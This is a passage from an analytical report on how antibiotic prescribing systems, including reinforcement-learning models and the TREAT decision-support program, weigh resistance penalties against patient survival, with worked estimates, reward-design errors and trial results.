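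Some published effects would make the loss even larger. A meta-analysis in *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality* found the risk of death 1.7 times as high with inadequate treatment, which would raise the loss to 2.9 deaths per hundred. In the septic shock cohort of *Adequate initial antimicrobial therapy as the factor assessing treatment efficacy*, 79.5% of survivors and 58.4% of those who died had received adequate treatment. Those shares imply mortality of about 42% with adequate treatment and 66% without it, for a loss of 3.4 deaths. *Initiation of inappropriate antimicrobial therapy results in a fivefold reduction of survival*, by Kumar, Ellis and colleagues, gives the largest estimate. The Hospitalist reports that 52.0% of the study's patients survived septic shock with appropriate treatment and 10.3% without it, which would put the loss at 5.7 deaths.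 All three estimates use observational data, and the first two do little or nothing to remove confounding, so the range of 0.5 to 2.0 is safer.

### A fair price for one course

Whether a penalty is too large depends on the size of the harm it represents. Dividing the deaths that resistance causes by the antibiotics that people take gives a rough estimate of that harm. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* reports 1.14 million deaths attributable to resistance in 2021. In *Global trends in antibiotic consumption during 2016–2023 and future projections through 2030*, Klein, Impalli and colleagues (2024) estimate that people took 49.3 billion defined daily doses in 2023, where a defined daily dose is the usual adult dose for one day. These figures give 2.3 deaths per 100,000 daily doses, or an average of one death for every 6,200 seven-day courses.

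The penalty must reach one death for every 27 courses to switch the man's treatment to cefazolin, which is about 225 times the average harm from resistance per course. This multiple rises from 90 to 340 as the extra deaths from inactive treatment rise from 4 to 15 per hundred patients. To switch him to no antibiotic, the penalty must be about 580 times the average harm. These figures already favour the penalty because they attribute all of the average harm to piperacillin-tazobactam and none to cefazolin. They also attribute every death from resistance to human use of antibiotics, although farms use them too.

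The same calculation applies to the weight copied from the Boston study. In septic shock, a 13.6-point margin is equivalent to counting one death for every 73 broad courses given, about 84 times the average harm.

For the bladder infections the Boston researchers built their system for, however, a correctly sized penalty favors nitrofurantoin over ciprofloxacin for the average woman, counting deaths alone. Giving her ciprofloxacin instead prevents an inactive treatment in 4.6% of cases, which saves fewer than 0.5 lives per 10,000 courses. The average harm of 1.6 deaths per 10,000 is more than three times as large.

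### Average harm, marginal harm and growth

A prescriber needs to know how many deaths one more course adds, which may differ from the average over all courses. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* estimates the elasticity of resistance, which is the percentage by which resistance rises when consumption rises by 1%. The estimate was 0.53 for quinolones, the class that includes ciprofloxacin, 0.29 for penicillins, 0.23 for other beta-lactams such as cefazolin and meropenem, and 0.02 for tetracyclines. If deaths rise in proportion to resistance, the harm of one more course is the average harm multiplied by the elasticity. For a penicillin such as piperacillin-tazobactam, that is one death in about 21,000 courses. The interval around the penicillin estimate runs from 0.06 to 0.69, all below 1, so the average overstates the harm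 of one more course.

Much of the harm from antibiotic use comes later. *Persistence of resistance*, which covers 26 countries, found that resistance rose immediately after an increase in use and kept rising for at least four years. It also rose when neighbouring countries used more. If use is steady, dividing this year's deaths by this year's consumption still gives a fair average, because the deaths caused by past courses balance those that this year's courses will cause later. If use is growing, that average is too low. The Global Burden researchers forecast 1.91 million deaths attributable to resistance in 2050, and dividing that figure by today's consumption raises the estimated deaths per course by about two thirds.

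A much harsher test uses the 8.22 million deaths forecast to be associated with resistance in 2050. That count is measured against a world in which the resistant infections never happened, so it includes people who would have died even if their infection had been susceptible. The table assumes seven-day courses and ten extra deaths per hundred inactive treatments.

| Basis of the price | Courses per death among other people | How many times too large the penalty must be before the man gets cefazolin |
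|---|---|---|
| Marginal harm of a penicillin | 21,000 | 780 |
| Average harm, attributable deaths in 2021 | 6,200 | 225 |
| Attributable deaths forecast for 2050, today's consumption | 3,700 | 135 |
| Associated deaths forecast for 2050, today's consumption | 860 | 31 |

Withholding a course may also do less to limit resistance than the penalty implies. *Persistence of resistance* found that cuts in use had little effect on resistance compared with increases. The review *Drug resistance reversal* reports mixed results from actual cuts. British doctors reduced sulfonamide prescriptions by 98% during the 1990s, but resistance in *E. coli* was still high in 2004. In Finland, halving macrolide use led to a similar fall in resistance among group A streptococci. Quinolone use fell in 16 European countries and resistance fell in 15 of them, which fits the high elasticity of that class.

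One argument supports a larger penalty for the sickest patients. *Potential impact of outpatient stewardship interventions on antibiotic exposures* suggests that a course taken by someone carrying more bacteria may do more to promote resistance, because a larger bacterial population offers more chances for resistance to arise. Treating a patient with an overwhelming infection might then cause more harm than average. Nobody has measured how much more, and it would have to be at least a hundredfold to change the man's treatment.

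### Published prices per prescription

In *The hidden societal cost of antibiotic resistance per antibiotic prescribed*, Michaelidis, Fine and colleagues (2016) estimated the same harm at $13 per American outpatient prescription, with a range of $3 to $95. Hospital care accounts for $9 of the $13. To calculate that $9, they started with the $41 billion spent each year on hospital care for resistant infections and attributed 35% of it to resistance. They assigned a fifth of that amount to human rather than animal use, and four fifths of the human share to outpatients, then divided by 263 million prescriptions. On the arbitrary assumption that broad drugs do twice as much damage as narrow ones, the price is $17 for a broad course and $9 for a narrow one. None of these figures includes the value of the lives lost.

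*Enumerating the economic cost of antimicrobial resistance per antibiotic consumed* (Shrestha, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) did include deaths, counting each as ten years of lost economic output. Its estimates of the cost of resistance per course in the United States range from $1.70 for macrolides to $18.60 for narrow-spectrum penicillins. The estimate for carbapenems is $2.70, so a system that used these costs as penalties would steer doctors away from penicillin and towards meropenem. This odd ranking arises because the method counts only the current burden of resistance, which in the United States is largely resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that it omits the effects of any future spread of resistance to last-line drugs.

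Estimates can be higher for hospital drugs. *Anti-microbial Use in Animals* reports a 2010 estimate of €15 per daily dose of a third-generation cephalosporin, the group that includes ceftriaxone, or €105 for a week. The highest recent estimate comes from Oppong, Gill and Roy (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness of biofire assay for respiratory infection testing*. They spread a projected $100 trillion loss to the world economy across 35 years of about 8 billion prescriptions each, which gives $357 (£286) per prescription. The projection is from the Review on Antimicrobial Resistance, which also expected 10 million deaths a year by 2050, about five times the newer forecast.

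Oppong and colleagues then cut the price to £106 to allow for causes of resistance other than human use. They multiplied it by a factor from Shrestha and colleagues, the correlation between countries' consumption and their resistance rates. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, not what share of one the other causes, so the reduced price is not clearly better founded than the full one.

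*Overcoming challenges in the economic evaluation of interventions to optimise antibiotic use* proposes calculating how large the cost of resistance would have to be to change the decision, then judging whether it is likely to be that large. This method doesn't require knowing the true cost. British health economists commonly value a year of life in full health at £20,000. Suppose a man of 70 who survives septic shock gains five such years. The 3.65-percentage-point difference in survival between his two drugs is then worth £3,650, about 13 times the highest published price of resistance. If inactive treatment caused only 4 extra deaths per hundred patients, the difference would be worth £1,460, still five times that price.

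### Last-line drugs

The large multiples do not apply to drugs that doctors hold in reserve. Resistance to carbapenems accounted for 216,000 of the attributable deaths in 2021, and people take few carbapenems. Carbapenems made up 0.20% of daily doses in the Vietnamese hospitals covered by *Purchase and use of antimicrobials in the hospital sector of Vietnam*. If that share held worldwide, there would be one death from resistance for every 65 courses of a carbapenem. Multiplying by the elasticity of 0.23 for beta-lactams other than penicillins gives one death per 280 courses.

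Both numbers are rough estimates. One country's hospitals are a poor guide to world consumption, and a larger share would lower the penalty in proportion. Other drugs also select for carbapenem resistance, and Shrestha and colleagues assume that quinolones, cephalosporins and broad-spectrum penicillins all do. However, Klein and colleagues found that carbapenem use rose by 74% in middle-income countries between 2016 and 2023, and today's deaths may understate the deaths that growth will cause.

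A justified penalty in this range can determine treatment in real cases. In septic shock, a penalty of one death per 280 courses offsets 3.5 percentage points of coverage, and one death per 65 courses offsets about 15. If meropenem adds only two points, either penalty justifies keeping the patient on the narrower drug. If it adds ten, the choice depends on which estimate is more accurate.

Hospitals can estimate how much coverage a carbapenem adds for their own patients. *Using local clinical and microbiological data* calculates how many patients must receive a carbapenem to prevent one mismatched treatment. At the academic hospital it describes, 6.7% of patients with suspected sepsis had Gram-negative bacteria in their blood. If a tenth of those infections were resistant to the standard drugs, about 150 patients would need a carbapenem to prevent one mismatch. Even if every hundred mismatches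 caused ten extra deaths, giving everyone a carbapenem would save only one life per 1,500 courses, far too few to justify it under either penalty. For a patient in shock with an earlier resistant infection, the same drug may add 30 percentage points of coverage. At the same death rate, treating such patients would save one life per 33 courses, which outweighs even the higher penalty.

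## Errors that inflate the penalty or shrink the patient's benefit

A correctly sized penalty would leave the man with septic shock on piperacillin-tazobactam, because only a penalty about 225 times the average harm of a course would switch him to cefazolin. Designers can still reach that multiple by accident. The break-even weight is the patient's benefit divided by the extra harm, so errors in the two compound. If a system doubles the harm and halves the benefit, a quarter of the usual weight is enough to change the treatment. *Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup) points out that games come with a score for a learning system to maximise, but medicine does not. Designers have to build the score themselves, and they can get it wrong in several ways.

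### Penalties that come out too large

The largest errors come from adding terms measured on different scales. Suppose a designer rates each drug's ecological cost from 0 to 1, gives cefazolin 0.2 and piperacillin-tazobactam 0.7, and subtracts the rating from the chance of survival. The error is easy to miss because both quantities run from 0 to 1. Piperacillin-tazobactam raises the man's chance of survival by only 0.0365, but its rating is 0.5 higher. With equal weights, the system treats giving two patients piperacillin-tazobactam instead of cefazolin as being as bad as one death. Even with a weight of 0.1 on the rating, which looks like a mild preference, the system gives him cefazolin. It gives him the right drug, piperacillin-tazobactam, only if the weight is below 0.073.

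Lee and Liu's efficacy term measures the fall in bacteria logarithmically, so a thousandfold fall counts as 3. They add 15 to this term when a severely ill patient receives the broad drug and subtract 80 when a mildly ill patient does. For half of the simulated prescribers, that deduction comes to 152 after weighting, while the whole weighted resistance penalty cannot exceed about 15. The prescriber therefore avoids the broad drug in mild illness much more because of this deduction than because of the resistance weight.

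A single dial between patient and community has the same weakness. Lee and Blumberg (2026), in *abx_amr_simulator*, describe a program for testing prescribing strategies that uses the reward

$$(1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{individual}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{community}}.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 is an even split only if a unit of each reward stands for the same amount of harm. *medR* (2026), a paper on reward design for clinical systems, cites evidence that small changes in such weights can greatly change the recommended treatment.

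A smaller error is counting the same harm twice. When a mildly ill patient in Lee and Liu's ward receives the broad drug, the simulation subtracts the 80 points and also halves the drug's kill rate from 2.5 to 1.25, well below the narrow drug's 2.2. Real antibiotics do not become weaker because the patient is only mildly ill, so the halved rate acts as a second penalty for overuse. In a real system, it would also lead the system to underestimate the broad drug's effect in any patient whose illness it had wrongly graded as mild.

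Harm to future patients can also be counted twice. In Lee and Blumberg's simulator, each prescription makes later infections more likely to be resistant, which lowers the reward from treating later patients. The community term then penalises the same rise in resistance, which is reasonable only if the term represents people outside the simulation.

Doubling the penalty would not change the man's treatment, but it could determine whether another patient gets a last-line drug. Suppose a carbapenem causes one death among other people per 280 courses and adds five percentage points of coverage for a patient in shock. A penalty that counts those deaths once offsets about 3.5 points, so the patient gets the drug. If the designer counts the same deaths again under transmission, because resistant bacteria spread to neighbours, the penalty offsets about seven points and the patient does not get the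 drug.

Penalties attached to a drug's label cause a different error, because they stay the same however much harm the drug does. Suppose the designer sets the penalty for a carbapenem at one death per 65 seven-day courses, the higher estimate, but doctors usually switch to a narrower drug after two days, when the laboratory results arrive. If the harm is proportional to the days of treatment, the correct penalty is one death per 228 courses. The full penalty offsets 15 percentage points of coverage and the correct one about 4.4, so a patient for whom the drug adds ten points is denied it only because the penalty ignores the length of treatment.

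Labeling a drug "broad" can even wrongly suggest that using it more will increase resistance. In Lee and Liu's model, the broad drug is also the best of the three at killing resistant bacteria. Their trained prescriber chose it in 56.6% of its decisions, compared with 33.5% for random prescribing, yet the ward's final resistant share was 48.2%, compared with 62.6% under random prescribing. A version trained with the highest resistance penalty almost never chose the broad drug, and it had more resistance and fewer cures than versions trained with lower penalties. Lee and Liu suggest that severe infections left without an effective drug may have lasted longer and spread further. They trained only one prescriber at each setting and did not calibrate the ward to a real hospital, so their results show only that this can happen.

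Applying a weight set for mild illness to a more serious one inflates the penalty relative to what the patient stands to lose. Using the Boston weight for septic shock instead of bladder infections multiplies the deaths by about a hundred, but using it for complicated urinary infections is also dangerous. *Cost-effectiveness of ceftolozane/tazobactam compared with piperacillin/tazobactam as empiric therapy* assumes that mortality in these infections is 1.8% when the initial antibiotic is appropriate and 7.2% when it is not. Giving up the full 13.6 percentage points of coverage that the Boston weight allows would then cause about 0.7 extra deaths per hundred patients, at least 50 times the figure for uncomplicated bladder infections. A designer could easily make this mistake, because both conditions are urinary infections and often involve the same bacteria.

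### Penalties now, survival later

In reinforcement learning, a system learns which sequence of decisions earns the highest total reward. Most such systems discount the future, multiplying a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step that passes before it arrives. Sepsis researchers commonly use four-hour steps and a factor of 0.99. Thirty days contain 180 such steps, so a reward for being alive on day 30 is worth

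$$0.99^{180} \approx 0.16$$

of its full value when the doctor prescribes. A resistance penalty charged at the moment of prescribing keeps all of its value. The penalty is therefore about six times too heavy relative to survival. For the man with septic shock, the break-even penalty falls from one death per 27 courses to one per 167.

Published sepsis systems discount survival much less than this because they attach the reward to the end of the patient's record. The best known is the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that recommends fluids and vasopressors. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) gives its reward as 100 for a patient who survives 90 days and −100 for one who dies, with a discount factor of 0.99. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used intensive-care records covering at most 80 hours, or 20 four-hour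 steps. A survivor's reward keeps at least 82% of its value over that time. Neither system penalises harm to others, so discounting could not make either trade a patient's survival for someone else's benefit. The risk arises when a designer adds an immediate penalty for such harm and follows patients for weeks.

Survival is also discounted more heavily when time steps are shorter and the discount factor stays the same, because there are more steps before the outcome. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and trained with a factor of 0.99 each time.

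| Length of a step | Value left in a survival reward after 80 hours | Value left after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 45% | 0.07% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 3% |
| 4 hours | 82% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 90% | 40% |

Their policies with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall, so other designers have a reason to shorten theirs. If they do, they should also raise the discount factor. Four one-hour steps at 0.9975 discount a reward about as much as one four-hour step at 0.99.

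Setting the discount factor to 1 removes the problem. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) did this in *ICU-Sepsis*, a simulated environment for comparing learning methods, "to prioritize patient survival over treatment speed". Another remedy is to count the harm when it would actually occur. In Lee and Blumberg's simulator, resistance builds up as doctors prescribe a drug and subsides when they stop, so most of the harm comes after the patient's recovery. But discounting that harm by a factor of 0.99 every four hours would make the penalty too small, because a death a year away would count for less than a billionth of a death today.

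Small penalties applied at every step also add up. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) describes a system that gave 15 points for survival, took away 15 for death, and gave smaller rewards along the way for improving organ function and lactate. Its designers limited the smaller rewards so that they would not outweigh the final one. If someone added a penalty of 0.1 points for every four hours on a broad antibiotic, it would total 4.2 points over a week. The man's extra 3.65 percentage points of survival are worth only 1.1 points on this scale, so the system would not give him the drug.

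*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) explains that researchers often reward only short-term improvement, rather than waiting to reward survival, because the link between a treatment and its result is easier to estimate over a few hours. But the patient's benefit then leaves out any deaths the treatment prevents later, while the penalty still counts.

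### Benefits that come out too small

Doctors treat sicker patients more often, so a system that learns from their records can underestimate the benefit of treatment. Epidemiologists call this bias confounding by indication. *Evaluating the Role of Antibiotics in Patients Admitted to Hospital* gives an example from a trial in liver disease. Among patients with no infection at the start, the 203 whom doctors had put on antibiotics died more often within 28 days than the 360 who received none. The treated patients had been sicker to begin with, and the difference in deaths disappeared once the researchers matched patients for severity.

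The same bias can hide a large benefit, as it did in the unadjusted data from Mezzadri and colleagues' study of resistant bloodstream infections. A system trained on those data would have estimated a benefit of roughly zero instead of about 7 percentage points. The break-even weight would then also be roughly zero, and almost any penalty would lead the system to withhold the drug. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* reports that one early sepsis system recommended lower doses of fluids and vasopressors for severely ill patients, and confounding may explain this too.

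The best-known case comes from a 1990s project to cut the cost of pneumonia care by identifying patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts it. One of the project's methods produced readable rules, including one that assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A system that followed the rule and sent them home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

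Suppose that 8% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when treated in intensive care, 20% would die if sent home, and 11% of other pneumonia patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records would rate the patients with asthma as safer than average, because 8% is lower than 11%. Admitting them actually reduces their risk of death by 12 percentage points, but the model cannot learn this because the records contain almost no patients with asthma who stayed at home. Even a small penalty for the cost of a hospital bed would then lead the model to recommend sending them home.

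The project's neural networks were more accurate than its other methods, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the same false lesson about asthma, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it. They could have corrected the networks for asthma too, but they had no way of knowing what else the networks had got wrong.

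When Caruana and colleagues applied a newer readable model to the records of 14,199 patients, asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which they suspected had the same cause. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) added heart disease to the list and pointed out that the unedited model is correct for an insurer, who needs to know how many patients will die under usual care. It is wrong for a hospital deciding who gets that care.

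The records in the 2015 study also coded a test as 0 if nobody had done it or if staff assumed the result was normal. The model assigned a lower risk to patients with no result for blood urea, a measure of kidney function, presumably because doctors rarely ordered the test for people who looked well. But a patient who has just arrived in an emergency department has no results yet, however ill he is, so a system that treats missing results as normal will underestimate his risk and the benefit of treating him.

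Statistical models also pull their predictions towards the average, especially when they have little information about a patient. Suppose meropenem adds two points of coverage for the average patient and 30 for a patient in shock who has had a resistant infection before. If the model captures only 30% of the difference between these patients, it predicts a gain of about ten points for the patient in shock. The higher carbapenem penalty offsets 15 points, so the system rejects a drug that would prevent three deaths per hundred such patients.

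Pulling predictions toward the middle is often sensible because it reduces the average error. If the model has no record of the earlier infection, ten points may be the right average for all patients with the same recorded data. The adjustment is a mistake when the doctor knows about the infection but the system has no record of it, or when the designer has smoothed away a difference that the data support. Lee and Blumberg's simulator lets researchers measure the effect of such gaps by adding noise, bias and delay to what the prescriber can see, including out-of-date tables of local resistance.

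A system that counts coverage but not its effect on survival weights every inactive treatment equally. *Is qSOFA Suitable for Early Diagnosis of Sepsis Among Bacteremia Patients* followed 3,898 patients with bloodstream infections that began outside hospital, of whom 670 died within 30 days. Inappropriate early treatment was associated with 1.55 times the odds of death. If 17% of patients die on an active drug, that ratio implies that about 24% die on an inactive one, or seven more per hundred. Raising coverage by ten percentage points would then save 0.7 lives per hundred patients.

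The same ten points of coverage are worth more or less to a patient depending on where the infection started, but a score based on coverage alone counts them equally. After adjustment, the odds of death were about four times as high when the infection came from pneumonia and a third as high when it came from the urinary tract. If 5% of a group would die on an active drug, an odds ratio of 1.55 gives 2.5 extra deaths per hundred patients given an inactive one. If 40% would die, it gives almost 11.

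### Scaling the benefit by life expectancy

The developers of TREAT, a program that advises doctors on antibiotics, deliberately reduced the patient's benefit. The program includes an ecological cost in its calculation. Leibovici, Paul and colleagues report in *The impact of a decision support treatment for antibiotic decisions* that medical departments at two Israeli hospitals, Beilinson and Rambam, installed it in 2015 and 2017. In *Choosing wisely antibiotic treatment to reduce futile therapy*, Paul and Eliakim Raz describe a version for patients who may be near the end of life.

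TREAT adjusted the survival benefit of antibiotics to the patient's life expectancy, using a score that predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days from something other than infection. For a patient predicted to die soon of heart failure, for example, surviving pneumonia brought less benefit, so the same ecological cost weighed more heavily. The score was developed on the records of 11,884 elderly inpatients at Rambam and tested on 1,974 patients there and 3,817 at Beilinson, all with suspected or diagnosed bacterial infections. Its AUC exceeded 0.8 in all three groups.

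With the score, TREAT restricted treatment for 46 of 463 patients (9.9%). The mean ecological cost was $920 for the doctors' own prescriptions, $346 for the original TREAT and $284 for the version with the score. The life-expectancy adjustment accounted for only about a tenth of the total saving, and TREAT's ordinary advice accounted for the rest. Paul and Eliakim Raz also asked infectious disease experts about the advice. The experts were more conservative than the modified system, which presumably means they were less willing to withhold treatment.

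Doctors had prescribed antibiotics to 368 of 413 patients who died within 30 days (89.1%), although staff said in a survey that antibiotics at the end of life should be reserved in the same way as invasive procedures. This could be read as evidence that the score prevented futile treatment, but the 89.1% covers only patients who died. Doctors cannot identify these patients in advance, and some may have had a real chance of survival when treatment began.

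Measuring benefit only by survival leaves out the relief that antibiotics can give dying patients. *Benefits and Harms of Antibiotic Use in End-of-Life Patients* notes that doctors may use them to relieve fever or respiratory secretions. *Antibiotic Treatment in End-of-Life Cancer Patients* found that benefits were generally more common than harms at a Swedish palliative care centre. Treatment seemed more likely to help in sepsis than in urinary infections, although the estimate was imprecise.

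The other reading is that some of the 46 patients were not dying, and that restricting their treatment would have made the prediction come true. Such errors can be common even with an AUC above 0.8. In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, doctors' predictions of death within 30 days had an AUC of 0.84. They identified 57% of the patients who died and wrongly expected 17% of the survivors to die. If 10 of every 100 patients die, predictions this accurate flag about 6 of them and 15 people who will live. TREAT adjusts the benefit by degrees, so its errors need not be this frequent, but a similar AUC does not rule them out.

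Underestimating how long a patient would live after septic shock can do much more harm than overestimating it. An active antibiotic improves the chance of surviving septic shock by about ten percentage points, and piperacillin-tazobactam is active in 94.4% of cases. At £20,000 per year of life, treatment is worth about £157 to a patient who would live one more month if he survived, and £9,440 to one who would live five more years. The highest published cost of resistance, £286 per prescription, exceeds the benefit to the first patient, so a system that subtracts it would withhold the drug from him. But if there is even a 1.4% chance that he would live five years, treating him is the better choice. A system will account for that chance if it weights the benefit by well-calibrated probabilities, but not if it treats the forecast as certain.

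Once a hospital acts on the score, the mistake may not show up in its own records. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a simple case. Suppose doctors used to treat everyone, the treatment helps everyone, and a new policy reserves it for patients with a good predicted outcome. The patients who lose the treatment do worse, as the model predicted, and the model's AUC stays the same or rises.

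For example, suppose that 80% of one group of patients and 40% of another, equally large group survive with antibiotics. A model that tells the groups apart has an AUC of 0.71. The hospital then stops giving the second group antibiotics, and its survival falls to 20%. The AUC rises to 0.80. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved, although 20 more of every 100 patients in the second group had died. If the hospital then retrained the model on the new records, it would predict even lower survival for that group.

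TREAT's score is partly protected against this loop because it predicts deaths from causes other than infection, so a death from an untreated infection should count against the score instead of confirming it. This works only if doctors assign the right cause of death, which is difficult in a frail patient with heart failure and pneumonia. If they record heart failure when the pneumonia was the cause, the score appears to have been right.

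Paul and Eliakim Raz compared the system's advice with what doctors prescribed, so their figures show how the recommendations changed, not what would happen to patients if doctors followed them. Given the experts' reluctance and the harm a wrong forecast could do, a hospital should not withhold antibiotics automatically on the basis of such a score. A hospital could test the score directly by taking the patients whose antibiotics it would have restricted, but whom doctors treated anyway, and counting how many were alive after 30 days.

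## Trials and simulations of systems that price resistance

Mistakes in setting a penalty matter less if systems that price resistance do well in practice. Most of the evidence from real patients comes from TREAT, the program whose life-expectancy version restricted treatment for about a tenth of patients. Researchers have tried much heavier penalties only in computer models.

### How TREAT ranks treatments

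Clalit Health Services' *Optimal Antibiotic Treatment of Moderate to Severe Bacterial Infections*, the registration of a later trial, describes TREAT as a causal probabilistic network joined to a cost-benefit model. The network links quantities such as the site of infection, the microbe and the patient's temperature, and the probability of each depends on its causes. When a doctor enters a finding, the program updates the probabilities of everything linked to it.

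For the man with septic shock, the network would estimate how likely each bacterium is to be responsible. Combining those probabilities with local resistance rates gives the coverage of each drug. If *E. coli* is 60% likely and 90% of local *E. coli* are susceptible to a drug, for example, that bacterium contributes 54 percentage points to the drug's coverage. The program then estimates how much the drug would improve his chance of survival, converts the gain into money and subtracts the costs:

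$$\text{Net}(a) = V\,G(a) - D(a) - H(a) - E(a).$$

$G(a)$ is the gain in survival compared with no antibiotic, and $V$ is the value assigned to a patient's survival. $D(a)$ is the price of the drug, $H(a)$ the expected cost of its side effects and $E(a)$ its ecological cost, with an extra charge for last-resort drugs. "No antibiotic" is also an option, with a net benefit of zero, so it ranks first whenever every drug's total cost exceeds the value of its survival gain.

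TREAT can therefore withhold treatment, but its prices are too low to make it do so in an obvious emergency. Suppose again that a survivor of septic shock gains five years worth £20,000 each, or about $125,000 in total. The man's extra 3.65 percentage points of survival on piperacillin-tazobactam are then worth about $4,560. TREAT would still choose that drug even if it assigned no ecological cost to cefazolin and $920 to piperacillin-tazobactam, the mean for doctors' prescriptions in Paul and Eliakim Raz's comparison.

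On the same assumptions, a charge of $346, the mean for TREAT's advice, equals 0.28 percentage points of survival. An antibiotic with 94.4% coverage raises an infected patient's chance of surviving shock by about 9.4 points. Leaving aside the drug's price and side effects, TREAT would therefore advise no antibiotic for a patient in shock only if the chance of a bacterial infection were below about 3%.

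The same charge has much more influence on the decision in a mild infection. If inactive treatment causes only one extra death per thousand patients, full coverage can add at most 0.1 percentage points of survival, worth $125. A $346 charge would then rule the drug out unless the program also valued faster symptom relief. Counting the benefit as survival reduces the penalty's influence in severe illness without a separate rule, whereas Howard and colleagues' urinary-infection algorithm changes the weight itself. This protection fails if the program misclassifies septic shock as a mild infection.

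### What happened when doctors used it

A 2006 cohort study compared TREAT's advice with what physicians had prescribed. TREAT chose an active treatment in 70% of infections, compared with 57% for the physicians. It advised no antibiotic for 23% of patients, while the physicians left 19% untreated. TREAT covered more infections while treating fewer patients because it directed antibiotics towards the patients and bacteria for which they were more likely to work. The study compared only treatment choices, so it could not show what would have happened to the patients if doctors had followed TREAT's advice.

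A randomised trial in three countries tested TREAT with 2,326 patients. Doctors treated 73% of infections with an active antibiotic when they had TREAT and 64% when they did not. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics fell with TREAT, and patients spent less time in hospital. Mortality did not differ significantly.

The trial was too small to show a difference in mortality. If every hundred inactive treatments cause seven extra deaths, giving active treatment to nine more of every hundred infected patients would save about 0.6 lives. If laboratories confirm an infection in about a third of patients, as they did in a later Danish study, that is about 0.2 lives per hundred patients in the trial. With 10% mortality, a trial would need about 700,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting that difference. A trial of 2,326 would have a margin of error of more than two percentage points, so it could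 not rule out a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm.

Leibovici, Kariv and Paul (2013), in *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT*, followed the 1,683 patients from one of the trial's hospitals, Beilinson in Israel. After 180 days, 74% of the TREAT group and 71% of the control group were alive, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.2). Survival was 77% among patients whose doctors followed TREAT's advice, a statistically significant difference from the control group (P = 0.04).

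The second comparison loses much of the protection of random assignment. Doctors may have overridden TREAT for the patients who worried them most, which would leave healthier patients in the group that followed its advice. The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Among patients with bacterial infections, survival was three percentage points higher in the full TREAT group. If nine more active treatments per hundred patients produced that gain, every hundred inactive treatments would have to cause 33 extra deaths, more than twice the highest plausible figure for septic shock. Chance is a more likely explanation, unless shorter hospital stays or less exposure to broad-spectrum antibiotics also saved lives.

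Results from Denmark were mixed. In one Copenhagen study, coverage was 86% for TREAT and 66% for physicians. *Evaluation of the decision support system for antimicrobial treatment, TREAT* (2014) included 511 patients on an acute medical ward, 162 of whom had a laboratory-confirmed infection. It also calculated how the hospital's guidelines would have performed if doctors had followed them perfectly.

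| Comparison | TREAT | Physicians | Local guidelines, followed perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 cohort | 70% | 57% | |
| Randomised trial | 73% | 64% | |
| Copenhagen, first study | 86% | 66% | |
| Copenhagen 2014, retrospective part | 65% | 51% | 79% |
| Copenhagen 2014, prospective part | 68% | 62% | 77% |

In the 2014 study, TREAT's ecological cost was significantly lower than that of the guidelines. It was also lower than that of the physicians' prescriptions, but that difference could have been due to chance. In the prospective part, TREAT's coverage was six points higher than the physicians', which could also have been due to chance. TREAT's drugs cost more to buy than those in the guidelines or the physicians' prescriptions. Hospital stay and mortality did not differ.

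TREAT's coverage was 9 to 14 percentage points lower than the guidelines', which could lead to more deaths. In sepsis without shock, inactive treatment causes 2 to 7 extra deaths per hundred patients, so that gap would cause between 0.2 and 1 extra death per hundred confirmed infections. Averaged over all 511 patients, and assuming that nobody else was affected, that is one extra death for every 320 to 1,750 people treated. The average harm from resistance is one death per 6,200 courses, so preventing all of it would not make up for the lost coverage, although the loss would be smaller if most of these infections were mild.

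Poor predictions could also explain the gap, even if TREAT's penalty was not too high. If the network had learned the wrong local mix of bacteria, it would choose badly even with no ecological cost. A hospital could separate the two causes by running TREAT on the same 162 patients with the ecological cost set to zero. The penalty was responsible if coverage rose to the guidelines' level, and the predictions were responsible if it stayed at 65% to 68%.

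The same uncertainty affects the favourable results, because all these studies compared a whole program with physicians or guidelines, and none reported the effect of changing the penalty alone. The extra coverage probably comes from the network, since a penalty on broad drugs can only discourage their use. With better predictions, a program can identify both the patients who need a broad drug and those whom a narrow one will cover. Where doctors are giving broad drugs to the wrong patients, a system can improve coverage and reduce ecological harm at once, as the Boston model also did. Once it has corrected those mistakes, raising the penalty further reduces coverage.

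### Routine use and a later trial

Leibovici and colleagues compared patients from before and after TREAT was installed for routine use at Beilinson (1,735 before, 5,930 after) and Rambam (492 before, 302 after). The share of confirmed infections treated appropriately rose by 24% to 51%, the fatality rate fell by 12%, and doctors moved from broad-spectrum to narrow-spectrum drugs.

But doctors used the program less and less until they had almost stopped, and the hospitals discontinued it. Many patients in the "after" group may have received no advice from TREAT, so it is hard to credit the program with the whole improvement. Other changes at the hospitals over the same years could have contributed. The researchers suggested that a successor should let doctors enter data and prescribe in one place, inside the patient's electronic file, and should offer advice on doses and answers that feel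 instantaneous. These suggestions indicate why doctors gave up on TREAT.

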